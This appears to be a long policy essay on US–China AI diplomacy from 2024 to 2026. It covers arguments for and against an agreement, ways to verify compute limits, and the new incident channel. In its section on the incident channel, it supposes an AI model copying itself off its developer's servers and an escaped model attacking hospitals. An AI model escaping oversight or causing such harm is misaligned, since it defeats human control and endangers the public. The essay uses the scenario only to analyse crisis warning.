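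Its two objections are harder to separate when Beijing leads the global body. In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to coordinate national rules and help developing countries obtain AI. A year later the chair's statement at China's annual AI conference backed an agreement to establish it, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). The statement also called for stronger safeguards on frontier models.

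Three days before Li's proposal, the White House had published an AI plan with a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The White House objected that too many of these bodies promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape technical standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Both objections would give Washington reason to stay out of an organisation based in Shanghai. The charge that Beijing uses such bodies to gain an advantage became part of the wider argument in 2026 over whether to sign any agreement with China.

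The allies that voted for the UN panel cannot object to global governance as such. If they avoid the Shanghai organisation, China's role in it is the more likely reason. They can also say, without insulting Beijing, that the UN already offers every country a seat.

### The network of safety institutes

China's exclusion, which began at Bletchley, had its most lasting effect on the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Britain announced the first institute at the Bletchley summit, and the United States soon set up its own. In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that had attended Sunak's closed session agreed in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) to cooperate on the science of AI safety. China did not take part when the network first met in San Francisco that November.

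Its membership was not limited to rich allies or to countries that build frontier models. Kenya joined, though it had not been at the closed session in Britain. Germany and Italy had attended that session but were not founding members. China had more advanced AI than most of the members. In 2024 it had no obvious institute to send. Chinese universities and research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart in February 2025, but China has remained outside.

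The founders' distrust of Beijing is the most likely reason, and it may not have been an objection in principle. A government that shares its methods for testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon or break into a power grid has to worry about who learns them. Clifford's remark that standards might align over time suggests he would have accepted some cooperation with China under other conditions, while Duncan Smith would presumably have refused it under any conditions.

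Chinese scientists can still read the published research, and they contribute to Bengio's report. The network's members also run the same tests on the same models and compare results, which shows them where their methods differ. American and Chinese government testers have no comparable routine. If one country warned the other about a dangerous model, the two sides might first have to argue about how to test it.

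## The 2026 argument over whether to sign an AI agreement with China

As Trump and Xi prepared to discuss AI at their May 2026 summit, American analysts began arguing about whether the United States should sign any AI agreement with China. They disagreed about whether a Chinese promise would be worth having and what the United States should offer in return. Few opposed holding talks.

### The case for refusing any agreement

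In July, Dodge and Hochberg took the hardest line. They reject every kind of AI arms control with China, based on four premises.

One objection is that Beijing will cheat while American law forces American companies to comply. Opponents who make this argument see the same pattern in the conduct of Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They put the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

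They also hold that a slowdown helps whichever side is behind. China trails in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if others slowed down while it sped up.

Their third premise is that nobody can inspect AI. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number. They argue that countries compete in AI over computing time, trained models and engineers, and that inspectors could not cap any of these.

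Finally, they argue that arms control has failed before. The other parties to Versailles knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the will to respond. They say that treaties with Moscow restricted only the side that complied, and made it harder for Americans to learn about the weapons covered. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, announced in 1953, spread nuclear technology and training that some countries later used for weapons.

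Only the premise about cheating is specific to China. A pause would favour the United States if China took the lead, and a model is as hard to inspect in France as in China. The historical examples also support the argument less than they seem to. Versailles failed because governments would not act on violations they could see, so better inspection would not have saved it. Atoms for Peace is a warning against sharing technology, which a mutual limit need not involve. Dodge and Hochberg also leave out the 1987 missile treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. The end of that treaty does support their case, though, because the United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking it but did not leave until 2019.

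Because an AI model largely wrote the paper's account of the current state of AI, its facts need checking. The well-known figures are right, including the $589 billion that Nvidia lost in market value in a single day in January 2025. Other statements need correcting, such as the claim that the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in Biden's White House, says in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026) that the Trump administration only stopped enforcing the rule, which is "still technically on the books".

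The paper also repeats a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model for under $6 million. That figure covered a single training run of an earlier model, and McGuire mentions private estimates that the real cost was about $500 million. A footnote adds that people had manually checked only about 198 of the thousands of flaws attributed to Mythos Preview. Two citations are also wrong. One attributes a National Defense Strategy quotation to the National Security Strategy, and the other names Lennart Heim as lead author of a paper led by Girish Sastry.

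Dodge and Hochberg mistakenly cite Chinese use of American cloud services as evidence that enforcement is incomplete. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, McGuire said that no law forbade this, and that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's or Amazon's machines. The government had left a gap in its rules, which is little evidence of whether it could enforce a rule it had written.

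### How well China has kept its promises

*Cooperate or Compete*, published by Force Distance Times in 2024, makes the fullest argument based on China's record. In it, Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argue that cooperation with Beijing has repeatedly backfired. They expect China to trade a show of cooperation on AI safety for access to American technology, sign rules that hold back American companies, break those rules, and then ask for more concessions in return for future compliance.

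Their best example is nuclear power. In 2006 China agreed to build its programme around a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. Hackers tied to the Chinese government stole Westinghouse's designs while the two sides were working together, and in 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking Westinghouse and other targets. By 2020 China had a state-owned competitor to Westinghouse. But Westinghouse had also agreed to hand over much of the technology as part of the sale, so theft explains only some of the competitor's progress.

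The other examples vary in strength. China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea but then, according to de la Bruyère and Picarsic, ignored requests to stop helping banned fuel reach the country. They say COVID-19 probably escaped from a Chinese laboratory that had received American money, but the origin of the virus remains disputed. They also cite new coal plants as proof that China broke its climate promises, but its main promise was that its emissions would peak before 2030, and building coal plants before then does not break it.

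De la Bruyère and Picarsic call hopes for cooperation with China on AI a fool's errand. They also say that cooperation with China "should be earned, not assumed", which sounds like a conditional objection, but they don't say what Beijing could do to earn it.

The closest precedent for a promise about AI is the 2015 agreement on hacking, because it also concerned software and gave neither side a right to inspect the other. Xi and President Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by computer to help their own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement and soon after the charges against the five officers. Xi was also reorganising the military, which may have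 disrupted its hackers. By late 2018 American officials were saying publicly that China had broken its promise, and prosecutors charged two more hackers, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which argues for more diplomacy, cites the 2015 deal on hacking for profit as an example of China's poor compliance. That is fair, although this kind of hacking declined for a time and the deal may have helped. American companies and intelligence agencies noticed when the hacking resumed, even without any right of inspection, but the US government had no response that would make China stop.

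China's record is better under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires inspections. China joined in 1997, declared a past weapons programme and has since admitted inspectors, although the US State Department still raises questions about some of its research. An American negotiator has good reason to expect China to cheat when the consequences would be small, but the record does not show that China breaks every promise.

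### Talking without signing

The week before the May summit, *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, welcomed talks but warned against signing anything. The institute supported a crisis line, voluntary norms and discussion of shared concerns, but feared that officials who wanted something to announce would let the talks drift into binding limits. It thought the Treasury Department, which was leading the American side, was especially likely to do this.

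The R Street Institute compares an AI agreement to two earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. The institute expects both problems with AI, because counting a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, reveals little about what the model can do, and a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that broke it.

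The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it shows what happens when states sign a ban that nobody can check. That makes it a good argument only against an AI treaty that also lacks inspections. Japan left the naval treaty openly, giving the required two years' notice. The United States had not built all the ships the treaty allowed, so Congress's reluctance to fund them had held the navy back more than the treaty had.

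The R Street Institute would presumably give the same advice about any powerful rival. It objects unless an agreement can be reliably verified, which it considers almost impossible.

Senators who spoke to Semafor after the summit did not divide by party. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted a dialogue that would lead to "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected the talks to lead to intellectual property theft.

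### Widening the American lead first

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, wants an agreement eventually but thinks one signed now would fail. He worked on arms control with Russia before he led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council. In his view, Beijing worries more about falling behind than about dangerous models, so it will not accept limits that stop it catching up. He sees three ways to change that:

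- Washington could loosen chip controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its word.
- It could tighten the controls until the American lead is so wide that Beijing wants limits on American AI for its own protection.
- It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten China's leaders as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow in 1962.

McGuire favours tighter controls, which he calls "maximum pressure", together with talks that cover only safety. He estimates the American lead at eight months and thinks strict controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He writes that China will make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he compared the two leading chip companies, estimating that Huawei would produce at most about 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. He added that Nvidia's best chip was about five times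 better than Huawei's and, based on Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times better within two years.

The eight-month figure matches the result of a government test, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used 16 sets of tasks and 35 models to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests in advance and some were not public, so developers could not have prepared for those.

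Later measurements mostly show a smaller gap. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that two Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

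In July, British and American government testers jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the general ability of a closed American model within 93 days, though it still trails the best by 11 or 12 points on another index.

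McGuire's plan remains untested because Washington has not closed the loopholes in the controls as he wanted. The shrinking gap between American and Chinese models makes the plan more urgent and harder to carry out. Chinese developers can train on the answers of American models, which lets them follow closely with fewer chips.

Experts split over the plan, according to the news site Domino Theory. Anthropic also wants tighter controls, arguing that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less safety work and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so tighter controls would also benefit it commercially. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, replied that portraying Chinese progress as theft "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

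Early nuclear diplomacy gives both of them some support. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. Moscow refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. In 1963, when the United States had far more warheads, the two countries agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. McGuire credits the Cuban missile crisis for that change, which suggests that a lead may not be enough to produce an agreement without a crisis.

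Under McGuire's plan, a wide American lead might make Beijing want limits on American AI, but it would also give Washington less reason to accept any. McGuire expects the United States to accept modest limits in return, but he doesn't say how large a lead would be enough. If officials always wanted a larger one, his conditional objection would block an agreement as effectively as an objection in principle.

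### Narrow cooperation between rivals

Mark Beall, who ran AI strategy at the Pentagon and now heads the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thinks the United States and China can compete for the lead in AI and still reach an agreement. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall, he proposes a "competition floor". The United States would tighten export controls and compete as hard as it could above the floor, while the two governments would coordinate below it against AI used as a weapon and AI that escapes human control. He accepts that Chinese companies cheat and steal chips, but he thinks cooperation could survive that because a dangerous Chinese model threatens Beijing too.

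Beall had recently met advisers to the Chinese Communist Party and heads of AI laboratories. When he mentioned that Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of them answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". McGuire describes the same attitude among Chinese military strategists, who see arms control as a way the United States weakened its rival. Beall's proposal avoids some of that suspicion because it asks for little. He wanted the May summit to produce one sentence recognising shared risks, and each side to name an official with authority to work on them.

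CNAS would start with military AI. It suggests that the two sides discuss what should happen if an AI system attacks the wrong target, or if a US and a Chinese drone ship collide. Some object that an agreement would bind Americans more than Chinese. CNAS replies that the United States already has principles for military AI, which 54 other countries support. If Washington promised only what it already does, it would lose very little from Chinese cheating.

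MacCarthy and Schonander take this idea further by proposing an exchange of technical practice in which each government would decide alone what to adopt. They point to the 2024 promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, which each side would have kept whatever the other did. They criticise McGuire for treating talks on AI safety as a route to an arms control deal, and they would not press China to restrict open-weight models, because Beijing would take that as an attack on its companies. Their approach could work despite almost any amount of distrust. But it cannot produce restrictions that a government would refuse to adopt alone, which would probably include a limit on the most powerful models.

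Even sharing safety methods carries some risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that better safety methods, or "seatbelts and brakes," could let Chinese developers move faster. It mentions the coded locks that prevent nuclear weapons from being fired without permission. American officials hesitated to share these locks with Pakistan, fearing that safer weapons would encourage it to keep more of them ready to use. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, McGuire described quiet cooperation with the Russians on the same locks as a success. The Russians already kept large forces on alert, so the locks were less likely to change how they deployed their weapons. China is still deciding where to trust AI, which makes its case more like Pakistan's.

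In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) tries to limit this risk. He proposes that the two sides compare ways of testing for extreme dangers, but withhold specialist knowledge of biology and the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data. He thinks the talks have better prospects than in 2024 because China has begun to invest more in safety. His example is the Shanghai AI Lab, whose tests for extreme risks gave results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his own company's. The lab's work means that American testers would have Chinese counterparts to talk to, although it does not prove that the Communist Party would accept limits.

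Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises, and Beall's proposal to tighten controls is incompatible with such a deal.

### Trading chips for a joint regime

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations and the host of its podcast with McGuire, would consider that trade. He told The Wire China in May 2026 that the United States should seek a joint system to keep the most dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists, and that it could be worth loosening chip controls to secure one. He would not give up the controls before getting something in return.

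Mallaby supported the controls in 2023 but changed his mind because Chinese models were only about six months behind, and because people raised AI safety with him unprompted during an eight-day book tour of China. He admits that about 30 conversations prove little. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but speeding up.

Under his plan, each government would review powerful models before release, much as drug regulators review medicines, and neither would allow dangerous ones to circulate as open weights. He argues that other countries would have to follow because none can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

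Mallaby responds to people who call Beijing untrustworthy that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who put missiles in Cuba, was hardly more reliable. But one of Mallaby's examples, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, dates from 1968, four years after Khrushchev lost power. The 1963 test ban would have been a better example, since Khrushchev was still in power then.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, gave Mallaby an objection that is harder to answer. He argued that an AI treaty would struggle to say what it forbids, because the same model can do harmless and harmful work, whereas a nuclear weapon looks nothing like a power station. McGuire told Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that Biden's officials had considered managing AI jointly with China. They rejected the idea because they thought they could secure a lasting lead and did not expect Beijing to cooperate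 in good faith.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts the value of the export controls that Mallaby would trade away. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, and the London think tank considers it outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint. If the controls achieve as little as Mallaby thinks, Beijing has less reason to make concessions for their removal. But Chinese officials and companies keep asking for relief, which suggests that the controls do hurt them. The controls may therefore matter more to both sides than Mallaby allows, which would make it easier to win support for the trade in Beijing but harder to defend it in Washington.

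### What inspectors could check

McGuire writes that any agreement signed now would be "impossible to verify", and Dodge and Hochberg say much the same. Recent research suggests that this is true of only some promises.

Large data centres are the easiest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure their size in H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant that satellites can see. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site equivalent to 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container.

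Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out that a government had hidden a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. After allowing for others that investigators could probably trace, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

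Whether that matters depends on how strict the limit is. Published proposals would cap the training of a single model at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ calculations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ a second. A hidden site running 10,000 of them at 40 per cent of full speed would reach 10²⁵ in about a month but would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷. Inspectors could therefore probably enforce a loose cap but not a tight one. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a cap would have to tighten over time to remain useful.

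Research is much harder to police. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of those advances. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. He lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance, including whistleblowers, interviews and searches, but says some are not ready. His doubts are more persuasive because he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and so he has an interest in showing that a ban could work.

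Inspectors would also need to learn what the machines in a declared data centre were doing without seeing a company's secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every cable to record a digital fingerprint of the data passing through. An inspector could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that an inspector who knows the exact settings can rerun a model's work and get identical results, so a mismatch would expose a false account of what a machine had computed.

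Nobody has yet built the system that these components would form. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the security features on current AI chips, which could certify what a chip is running, do not yet work across many chips at once. Training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of chips.

Enforcing export controls on chips could give governments practice in verifying an AI agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check where exported chips end up. In one, a chip answers a signal from a trusted server, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is. These methods would detect violations but not prevent them, and governments could later adapt them to an AI agreement. Dodge and Hochberg propose strict control of chips, including those already sold, as an alternative to an agreement. Their proposal has an awkward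 implication, because to enforce it Washington would need to know where the chips are and who is using them, which is much of what inspectors would need to know under an agreement.

Some promises can be checked without inspectors. If China agreed not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability, anyone could download a model that broke the rule and test it. At the other extreme, no inspector could confirm that a human will always make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

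### A worked illustration

A simple calculation shows how much better verification could change the case for signing. The numbers are invented. Let q be the chance that China cheats and p the chance that the United States detects it. If China complies, the United States gains B. If China cheats undetected, the United States loses L. If it catches China cheating, it gains and loses nothing. Signing is then worth

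(1 − q)B − q(1 − p)L

Suppose that B is 10, L is 30 and China is as likely to cheat as to comply. If the United States would detect half of all cheating, signing is worth 5 − 7.5, or −2.5. If it would detect 80 per cent, signing is worth 5 − 3, or +2. The break-even point is a detection rate of two-thirds, and it rises quickly as trust falls:

| Chance that China cheats | Detection needed to break even |
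|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 89% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 100% | 100%, and signing is never worth more than zero |

Someone with a conditional objection can change sides when p rises. Someone who is certain that China will cheat expects no gain from compliance, so even perfect inspection only raises the value of signing to zero. Research on fingerprinting cables will not persuade that person, or someone who thinks any agreement with the Chinese government is morally wrong, since the moral objection does not depend on B, L or p.

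A person who thinks cheating is 90 per cent likely may have only a conditional objection, but they would need inspectors to catch almost all of it, and no current method can do that for small sites. In a Senate vote, that person would probably vote no, as would someone who objects in principle.

Changing the terms can help more than improving detection. MacCarthy and Schonander, like CNAS, favour promises the United States would keep anyway, which brings L, the US loss if China cheats, close to zero. Signing then has some value unless China is certain to cheat, even if nobody can detect the cheating, although the gain from such a modest promise may be small.

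The formula treats q and p as independent, but governments cheat less when they expect to get caught. If raising the chance of detection to 80 per cent also cut the chance of cheating from 50 to 30 per cent, signing would be worth 5.2 instead of 2. McGuire relies on this effect when he predicts that a large American lead would make China comply.

It also assumes that catching China in a violation cancels the loss. That is true only if the United States finds out in time and then acts, which the parties to Versailles did not do. Koopmanschap and Barten's study also leaves out the response to a violation. A false alarm could do harm too, if it led the United States to abandon an agreement that China was keeping.

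Finally, refusing to sign has a value of zero in the calculation. If refusing led to an unrestrained race worth −5 to the United States, the agreement, worth −2.5, would be the better choice. Dodge and Hochberg would reject the −5 because they expect the United States to win the race.

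## The official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials began talking about AI in 2024. Since May of that year, the two governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, more vaguely, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these promises is legally binding. Objectors criticised this kind of diplomacy, but no public evidence shows that they prevented a stronger agreement, and there is much better evidence that Trump did not want one.

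### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Geopolitechs newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the two delegations. The State Department and the White House's National Security Council led the American side and brought specialists in AI safety and sensitive technologies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator.

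Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had once used climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of risk.

In Geneva, each side raised a complaint that the other was not going to resolve there. The Americans objected to the misuse of AI, including by China. They gave no details in public, though Geopolitechs suggests they meant surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, especially the export controls on chips. They also wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global rules, which the Americans would not endorse. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project, but each published an account calling the talks constructive.

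A month earlier Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, who was about to leave Congress, had argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should try to win its competition with China instead of managing it. They were criticizing Biden's whole China policy, but the Geneva talks were a clear example of the approach they opposed. The American account of the meeting described open channels on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition".

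Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they would not negotiate over their technology controls and were not seeking joint research. This reassured people who feared that the US would trade access to chips for promises, but not those who thought holding talks at all was a mistake. It also ruled out negotiation on the subject that mattered most to China.

In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but none took place before Biden left office. Biden had already dropped out of the presidential race by the August agreement, so Beijing had little reason to work out details with officials who would soon leave office. In December his administration tightened the chip controls again. Trump's officials were lukewarm about reviving the talks when they took over, according to Geopolitechs, and dealt with China on AI mostly through arguments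 over chips and computing power.

All of this can be explained without the objectors. They may have made it harder for Biden to offer concessions on chip export controls, but his own officials had designed those controls and believed in them.

### The promise on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement, but each government included the promise in its own account of the meeting, which made it a political commitment. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike.

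The promise of human control covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but not the AI systems that inform it. If an AI system gave a president a false warning of incoming missiles and recommended immediate retaliation, the president would still make the decision, but would have only ten minutes and no other information.

Objectors had no vote in which to defeat the Lima promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also had very little to criticize, because the promise required no change in American practice. The Pentagon had adopted the same rule for American nuclear weapons in 2022. Britain and France had made similar commitments, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match them. It was China that had changed its position. Two months before Lima, it had declined to endorse a document on military AI that about 60 countries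 backed at a conference in Seoul.

Congress wrote a similar principle into the annual defence law it passed that December, so a member who denounced the Lima promise would have been opposing American policy. The timing also helped, because Trump had won the election eleven days before the promise, and anyone who disliked Biden's diplomacy could expect it to end in January.

For these reasons, the Lima promise is weak evidence of how strong the objectors are. Someone sure that Beijing breaks its word would think the promise worthless but would struggle to explain what harm it did.

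### From the Beijing summit to the first dialogue

Official talks on AI resumed only after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The White House had not announced it, although Trump and Bessent had talked about it on television.

Bessent's and Trump's accounts, which Geopolitechs reprints, did not quite match. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists. He mentioned the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos and stressed that the Chinese were substantially behind. Fox News asked Trump whether he and Xi had agreed on guardrails. He said they had discussed them, but that it was "a little hard" to propose them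 while the two countries were competing. A moment later he said he did want some.

There is no public sign that the R Street Institute's warning before the summit or Senator Blumenthal's doubts after it changed the plan. Bessent may have emphasized the American lead to calm such critics, but he has said the same thing to many audiences. The White House may have stayed silent out of caution, or because it did not yet have much to announce.

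Four months passed before the dialogue began. In late July Trump said that he and Xi would discuss AI, and a Chinese spokesman replied that Beijing was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed, as reported in Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). On 7 September a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about reports that talks would take place within weeks. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to 邵 and 冯's Xinhua report, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (2026).

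The first session took place on the weekend before Xi's state visit, during a round of trade talks that also covered tariff cuts and the trade truce. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported it on 21 September. Three days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that it was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz reported that Bessent pressed for an incident channel that weekend.

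Diplomats and security officials had run the 2024 meeting in Geneva, but in 2026 the US Treasury and China's trade negotiators did the groundwork. Bessent had direct access to the main business between the two presidents, which probably made it easier to get AI onto the agenda. But a negotiator who handles tariffs, chips and AI together can trade one for another, which is the kind of bargain many objectors fear most.

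### Washington, September 2026

American officials announced the plan for an incident channel before Trump and Xi met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California. The leaders' meeting seems to have added little on AI. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that it had produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and pointed to the Justice Department as the main safeguard. Xi called for the technology to stay under human control.

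The White House published its list of results late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts. They are nearly identical on AI, but the White House wrote that the next exchange would be "by November 2026", and the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed on the name "super intelligence", which the Chinese text does not use.

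The lists were far more precise about other subjects than about AI. The AI items contained no number and no deadline except the date of the next meeting. On trade, Wu reports that China promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, that the two sides kept working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods, and that they extended their trade truce by two months. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and handling crises between their armed forces.

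Trump faced pressure over AI in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from well-known people in politics and the technology industry, and a group of Senate Democrats had asked him to seek a formal agreement with Xi. He did not take up their request. At the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

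On 28 September, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI. Guo answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

### What the incident channel leaves open

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz pointed out in September that the governments have not said publicly what kind of incident would justify using it or what a warning would contain. Nearly two months later, there was still no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

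*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what the November talks should settle. The two sides would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control. They would then have to agree on which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. The account wrote that the channel could not remain a verbal promise.

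The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, also began without a list of events that required its use. In 1971 the two governments signed an agreement requiring each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. It was an executive agreement, so the Senate did not vote on it. The United States and China could add reporting duties to the AI channel in the same way.

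The two governments would find it harder to define what triggers the duty to warn. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but if an AI model copied itself onto a server outside the company that built it, engineers might need days to find out whether it was disobeying its instructions, following a careless one or working for a hacker. The company would usually know first, so the government couldn't warn anyone until the company reported the incident. A useful warning would also reveal information that others could exploit. If Washington told Beijing that an escaped American model was breaking into hospitals through a flaw in a common type of router, Chinese engineers could protect their hospitals, but Chinese hackers would learn about the flaw too. Both governments therefore have a reason to wait until they are certain, and the warning may come late as a result.

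Objectors who expect China to cheat would predict that it will use the channel to learn about American accidents and keep quiet about its own. That could well happen. China has ignored calls before, notably in February 2023, when its defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon. But China's silence would leave the United States in the same position as having no channel. The United States would be worse off only if it had cut back its own monitoring, acted on a false warning or disclosed more than it needed to.

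### Shenzhen and the November round

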